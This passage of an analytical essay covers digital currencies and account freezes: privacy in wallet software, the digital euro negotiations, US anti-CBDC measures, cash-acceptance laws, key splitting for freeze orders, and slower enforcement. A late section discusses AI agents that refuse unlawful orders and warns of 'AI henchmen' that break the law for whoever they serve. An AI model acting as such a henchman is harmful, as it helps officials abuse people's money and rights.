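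Any of these limits also reduces how long someone can live on her coins after a freeze. If she spends €900 a month, €3,000 lasts a little over three months. A withdrawal limit of €100 a week would make it almost impossible to build up that reserve while paying for groceries with coins.

### Privacy that an update can remove

The mathematics protects Edith only if her phone follows the protocol. An update to her wallet could secretly send the blinding factor to the bank with every withdrawal. Her payments would work as before, but the bank could link every new coin to her.

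Chaum and colleagues would make the software free, so that anyone could read it, change it and distribute their own version. Experts could then find a hidden change, and users could switch to another wallet. This is a safeguard, but a government could forbid banks from dealing with wallets it hasn't approved, and most people install whatever their app store offers. Old payments are safer than new ones, because an update can't recover blinding factors that the phone has already deleted. But a wallet needs to keep the blinding factors for unspent coins, in case the central bank has to cancel a stolen key and refund people.

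Goodell and colleagues warn that if one party both processes payments and sets the rules, nothing stops it from changing the rules without notice. They prefer a network of separate companies that would each have to put a new rule into effect. *A Scalable Architecture for Electronic Payments* (2021) partly addresses this risk with blind-signed coins that contain their own proof of validity. The central bank takes no part in individual payments and keeps no database of coins that it could tamper with.

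Central banks have shown little interest in giving up this control. Nijsse and Pinto examined 20 CBDCs and found that strong privacy is often proposed but dropped before launch. By then, central banks have usually stopped saying which cryptographic methods they use, and public documents don't show whether the secrecy is deliberate. Nijsse and Pinto trace the loss of privacy to four causes: regulators want to see transactions, the cryptography takes a lot of computing power, nobody has settled who pays when something goes wrong, and the institutions have little incentive to hide data from themselves. Only the demand for computing power is mainly a technical problem, and Tourbillon's results with ordinary cryptography suggest that engineers can solve it.

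## Legal limits and who can lift them

A law could forbid wallet updates that secretly reveal who is paying. Laws can limit control over money in five main ways: they can ban a state digital currency, ban programmable money, restrict who sees payment records, require a court's approval to freeze money, or require shops to accept cash. A country can have only one of these laws, and a government barred from one form of control may use another.

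### What the digital euro law would forbid

In June 2023, the European Commission proposed a law stating that the digital euro "shall not be programmable money". The Council, where national governments vote, and the European Parliament have since written their own versions, and the two are now negotiating a final text. *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026), a guide to the talks by the law firm Freshfields, does not list the ban among the disputes, so the ban will probably survive.

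The ban would prevent the ECB from issuing euros that expire on a set date or work only in grocery shops. It would not prevent conditional payments, the law's term for programmable payments. The Council of the EU's *Single currency Package* (2025) calls for engineers to design the system with these payments in mind, mainly for trade between businesses. Its expected uses of the digital euro also include government payments to people. A welfare office might therefore be able to withhold a benefit until a school confirms that the recipient's child has attended. The euros would carry no restrictions once paid, but a parent who needed the money would have little choice about accepting the condition.

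Account freezes are the larger gap in these limits. An official could not program a critic's digital euros to fail at the station, but he could still freeze her account if the law gave him grounds. The Council's version makes digital euros the property of their users, whereas a bank balance is only a debt that the bank owes. Ownership protects people if their payment firm goes bankrupt, but it doesn't help against a freeze, which blocks the use of money without changing who owns it.

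The ban also wouldn't affect restrictions on other kinds of money. Germany could keep its payment card for asylum seekers, with its €50 limit on cash, because the card doesn't use digital euros.

### Where the Council and the Parliament differ

The Council agreed its position in December 2025. The Parliament's economic committee approved its own on 23 June 2026 by 43 votes to 14, with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026). Two groups on the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists and Patriots for Europe, objected to opening negotiations. Bonini's *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (2026) reports that the full Parliament rejected their objections on 9 July.

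| | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Offline payments | Available from the first issue, with specific rules for checking that a payment is genuine | Also available, with different technical safeguards |
| Personal data | Detailed rules on what payment firms and central banks may process | More emphasis on consistency with EU privacy law |
| Who sets the holding limit | The Council, by a reinforced majority, on an ECB recommendation agreed with the Commission | The Commission, informed by the ECB; the Parliament and Council could object but not amend |
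| Companies' holdings | The ECB works out the details; the limit could be zero | Almost none allowed |
| Oversight of the ECB | – | Rules against conflicts of interest, reports after the pilot, and an advisory platform for the rulebook |

The last row matters because the ECB would write many of the detailed rules itself. Under the Council's version, it should consult the EU's data protection supervisor when a rule affects people's rights over their data, but it would not need the supervisor's consent.

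The Parliament and the Council both want strong privacy, especially offline. La Stampa's *Svolta sull'euro digitale* summarises the Parliament's position as protecting users' identity and forbidding banks to keep their data. That prohibition presumably has exceptions. The Council would apply anti-money-laundering law, which requires banks to keep records for years, to the digital euro, with adjusted rules for offline payments.

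An earlier draft in the Parliament would have made the holding limit easier to lower than to raise. According to the European Parliament's *Digital euro*, an overview of the legislation, the Commission could have lowered the limit through a delegated act, a rule it makes itself, subject to objections. Raising the limit would have required a full legislative proposal. The Commission could also have set a lower cap on offline holdings to fight money laundering. This arrangement suits a regulator who fears that savers will empty their bank accounts. Someone who fears a freeze would want the limit to be easier to raise than to lower, because she would have to live on the money already on her device.

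### The judges and the unfinished deal

On 19 November 2026, negotiators gave up at 4:30 a.m. after more than 14 hours of talks. Coinlabs reports that they could not agree on fees for shops or on access for people under another country's sanctions that the EU doesn't recognise. They discussed several cases, including the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. *Euro digitale a rischio flop* (Zazoom, 2026) reports that a meeting planned for 2 December was postponed to 9 December, or 17 December at the latest.

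American sanctions have cut these judges off from American card networks, and a European digital currency that had to be open to them could let them pay again. Their situation supports central bankers' best argument for the project. Freshfields explains that the ECB and the Commission want public digital money because people use less cash and Europe depends on foreign card companies. Central bankers add that, unlike those companies, they have no commercial use for payment data. Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026) reports that an ECB official dismissed fears about privacy at a conference in Lisbon in November.

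But a judge would still need a bank or payment firm to open her digital euro account, and one that does business in the United States might be afraid to serve her. The law would have to require some firm to accept her, and protect that firm for doing so.

The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that a digital euro pilot with 36 payment firms will begin in the second half of 2027, with central bank staff rather than the public as customers. The ECB hopes to be ready to issue the currency in 2029 if the law passes in time.

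### America's ban on a state digital currency

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that forbids US federal agencies to establish, issue or promote a CBDC unless the law requires it. The order also revoked President Biden's March 2022 order, which had called for urgent research on a CBDC. The next president could revoke Trump's order just as easily.

An Act of Congress would be harder to undo. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act by 219 votes to 210. The bill would stop the Federal Reserve from issuing a CBDC, directly or through banks, with an exception for a digital dollar that is open to everyone and as private as cash. Supporters failed to get the ban into that December's defence bill. In March 2026, the Senate passed a housing bill containing a temporary version that would expire at the end of 2030. The Federal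 Reserve had said in 2022 that it did not intend to issue a CBDC without clear support from Congress and the president.

The libertarian Cato Institute makes the best case for a permanent ban. In *Central Bank Digital Currency*, Nicholas Anthony and Norbert Michel (2023) argue that a CBDC would connect the government directly to every citizen's money and remove the little protection that private banks still provide. Promises about the design can't guarantee how the currency will work, because a later government can change the design. It is also much easier to keep a ban on a currency that doesn't exist than to take one away from an agency after millions of people have begun to use it.

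The main objection is that private money can be controlled in the same ways. Trump's order promotes dollar stablecoins, and the GENIUS Act requires their issuers to be able to freeze them when lawfully ordered. Someone who moves her savings into a stablecoin to avoid government control would still hold money that a federal agency could order the issuer to freeze. Cato's scholars are at least consistent, since they also want Congress to cut back the monitoring that banks already do for the state. Politicians who oppose a CBDC but leave that monitoring in place have a weaker case.

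The ban still does some good, because it prevents a central ledger like Russia's, where one public institution can close any account.

### Bank records and freezes without a hearing

A ban on a CBDC also doesn't change the government's access to existing bank records. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. Congress responded two years later with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, under which a federal agency generally needs the customer's consent, a subpoena or a warrant to obtain these records. The Act exempts reports that banks must file under other federal laws, including reports of suspicious transactions. The government can therefore collect more data by requiring banks to report more, without changing the privacy law.

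Few countries require a judge to approve every freeze beforehand, because a suspect who hears about the application could move the money first. Courts usually insist on reasons and a hearing afterwards, which can take years. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism, in October 2001. In September 2008 its highest court ruled that the freeze had violated his rights, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure, and they put him back on the sanctions list. He came off it in 2012 and won his final case in 2013, almost twelve years after the freeze began.

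### Laws that protect cash

On 8 March 2026, Swiss voters rejected a campaign's proposal that the constitution guarantee enough coins and banknotes and require a popular vote before any other currency could replace the franc. About 73% accepted the government's alternative, which names the franc as the currency and obliges the Swiss National Bank to ensure the supply of cash. Both provisions already existed in ordinary law, but the vote made them much harder to repeal, because a change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

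Swiss shops can still refuse cash, however. A woman whose account is frozen needs somewhere to spend her banknotes as well as a central bank that prints them. Other countries protect this more directly:

- Norway strengthened the right to pay in cash in October 2024. Most staffed shops must accept it for purchases up to 20,000 kroner (about $2,000).
- Australia has required larger grocery and fuel retailers to accept cash since January 2026, for purchases up to A$500 and between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m.
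- Slovakia put a right to pay in cash into its constitution in 2023, but sellers may refuse for reasonable or generally applicable reasons.

The Australian rule covers only a small part of the economy, but food is what someone with a frozen account needs most urgently.

The EU's rules on cash are part of the same package as the digital euro. La Stampa's *Euro digitale, eurodeputati pronti ad avviare i negoziati con Consiglio* reports that nobody in the Parliament contested the cash rules, so talks on them could begin at once. Piero Cipollone of the ECB's Executive Board wants lawmakers to finish both the cash and digital euro rules by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026). The EU's highest court has already held that a creditor generally can't refuse legal tender for a debt. A shop can often avoid that rule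 by announcing before the sale that it takes only cards, because the customer doesn't owe anything yet.

None of these laws makes an employer pay wages in cash, so they help with spending money much more than with getting it.

### What it takes to lift a limit

| What the limit forbids | Example | What an official could still do | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state digital currency | US executive order of 2025 | Order a bank or stablecoin issuer to freeze money | The president alone |
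| Programmable money | Draft law on the digital euro | Have a digital euro account frozen | The Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Access to bank records without legal process | US law of 1978 | Read the reports that banks must file | Congress |
| Freezes without reasons or a later hearing | EU court rulings since 2008 | Freeze first and explain later | Later judges, or governments by changing the treaties |
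| Refusing cash | Norway's rule of 2024 | Freeze wages before anyone withdraws them | Norway's parliament, by simple majority |

A simple majority is a weak barrier when one party controls parliament, though a repeal happens in public. The EU's procedure is a stronger barrier. The Commission would have to propose the change, and the Parliament would have to agree, as would at least 55% of the countries that use the euro, representing at least 65% of those countries' population. No national government could make the digital euro programmable on its own, but it could still pass a law letting its police freeze more accounts.

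Constitutions are usually harder to change than ordinary laws, unless the ruling party has the votes. Hungary added a right to pay in cash in April 2025, in the fifteenth amendment to a constitution adopted only in 2011. The governing party had the two-thirds majority needed to pass it alone. The same amendment let the government suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals, who would have little use for the right to pay in cash if they could no longer stay in the country.

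A government can use emergency powers to get round a legal limit without repealing it. The American sanctions on the judges in The Hague rest on a 1977 law that lets the president block foreigners' property after declaring a national emergency. Congress originally intended that a majority of both houses could end an emergency. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such votes have no legal force unless the president has had a chance to veto them, so Congress now normally needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency against the president's wishes. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept it in force for more than 45 years.

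Courts can rule that an emergency was unlawful, as they have in Canada, but the first ruling there came almost two years after banks released the accounts. A leader who needs the money frozen only until election day may not mind losing the case later.

### Splitting the power to freeze

Engineers can build some limits into the payment system, so that changing the law is not enough. For example, the system could accept a freeze order only if it carries a valid digital signature, and several institutions could each hold part of the key that makes the signature. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key like this in 1979. In a version with small numbers, the secret key is 7 and any two of three institutions can recover it:

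```
line:           y = 7 + 4x      (the key is y when x = 0)
court:          x = 1           share 11
central bank:   x = 2           share 15
ombudsman:      x = 3           share 19
```

If the court and the ombudsman combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. Going back one step from 11 gives the key, 7. The court's share alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through that one point could start anywhere. Newer methods let the institutions sign an order together without putting the whole key in one place.

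How well this works depends on how independent the institutions are. The table gives the chance that an abusive order goes through if each institution decides separately.

| Approval needed from | If each approves 20% of abusive orders | If each approves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | 20% | 80% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

Splitting the key among institutions that usually resist the ruler gives good protection. But if he controls most of them, requiring approval from any three of five is worse than requiring it from one particular institution, because he can go to whichever three will cooperate. Requiring all five is safer against abuse, but one slow office could block the freezing of stolen money. A sensible compromise might require several institutions to impose a freeze and only one, such as a court, to lift it.

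A government that controls the engineers could also have them remove the signature check. Splitting the key makes this harder to do secretly, especially if outsiders can inspect the software.

### Public logs and compensation

A public log would help outsiders notice abuse. Each entry could give the date, the authority and the legal basis of a freeze, without the person's name. If each entry also includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, nobody can delete or alter an old entry without breaking every later fingerprint. If the operator left out a freeze, the person whose money was frozen could search the log and show that the entry was missing. The authorities could delay an entry for a few days when publishing it might warn a suspect.

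Even if a public log of account freezes left out names, a jump from 40 freezes a week to 4,000 before an election would be obvious. Russia's commission could hardly have kept a list of more than 3,000 people secret if every freeze had produced a public entry. However, a government that wants to frighten its critics may be glad to publicize how many accounts it has frozen, so a log is most useful where voters or judges can act on it.

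Compensation would restore some of the cost that automation removes. In the earlier example, a model wrongly flagged 499,500 people in a country of 50 million. Paying each of them €50 a day for a 30-day freeze would cost the state about €750 million, far more than the cost of having AI read every payment once. That would give a finance minister good reason to ask how accurate the model was. But paying only the people mistaken for marchers would do nothing for the marchers themselves. To protect them too, the state would have to compensate anyone whose money it froze for lawful conduct, including attending a lawful march. Taxpayers would bear the cost, though, and a parliament can take away the right to compensation.

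### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI agents take over work from bank clerks and officials, their designers could make them refuse illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever they serve, and think governments in particular should not use them. The threat of later punishment is often too weak to restrain officials, who may have legal immunity. Human subordinates can refuse to take part in a crime, and O'Keefe and colleagues want to keep that protection when AI does the subordinates' work.

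Two cases described earlier suggest where a law-following agent would help. In Nigeria, a bank froze Gatefield's account almost three weeks before a court approved the freeze, and such an agent might have asked for the legal basis. In Henan, officials gave depositors red health codes without authority. An agent that knew the rules and saw that the depositors had not been near an outbreak would have had good reason to refuse.

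A law-following agent would probably have made no difference in Canada, because the government's order was in force when banks obeyed it and judges ruled against it only later. An agent that refused every order a court might overturn would be useless to any government. In Russia, most freezes follow the law as written, so the agent would carry them out. The proposal therefore does little about a ruler who can write the law, though it limits officials who break it.

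An AI agent would have to check each order before a name was added to the blocking software's list, and officials would need a quick way to appeal to a judge when they thought the agent had wrongly refused one. Whoever trained the agent would also influence how it interpreted the law, so outside experts should be able to test it with sample orders.

### The case for slower enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that governments should deliberately keep some inefficiency when they automate enforcement. Legislators write laws expecting police to miss many offences and let some of the others go. If machines catch and punish every violation, the same law becomes much harsher than legislators intended. People are also better than software at seeing when a rule doesn't fit the circumstances. So if software makes offences far easier to detect,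 governments might still require a person to decide on each punishment.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers asked 52 programmers to write software that issued speeding tickets, using data from a real car journey of about an hour. The results depended heavily on the programmer, with some programs issuing no tickets and others issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. A rule such as "freeze accounts linked to extremism" leaves far more room for interpretation than a speed limit.

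A serious objection to slow enforcement is that it also helps criminals and can be unfair. People with good lawyers benefit most from delay, and which offenders get away may depend on luck or an official's prejudices. When hackers took money from Binance, waiting a day for a judge would probably have let them move most of it out of reach.

A time limit could deal with much of this by making a freeze quick to start and slow to continue. For example, an authority could freeze an account at once, but the freeze would end after seven days unless a judge renewed it, and each renewal would take the judge half an hour.

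| Accounts frozen | Judges' time per week | Full-time judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as in Nigeria | 10 hours | Less than one |
| 280, as in Canada | 140 hours | Three or four |
| 10,000 | 5,000 hours | 125 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 hours | 6,250 |

The limit would barely slow an order against 20 organisers, who would have to rely on the judge being fair. It would make a freeze on half a million people almost impossible to maintain if judges had to decide each case separately. A government could avoid that work by letting one judge approve a list of thousands of names, or by having AI draft the decisions for judges to sign.
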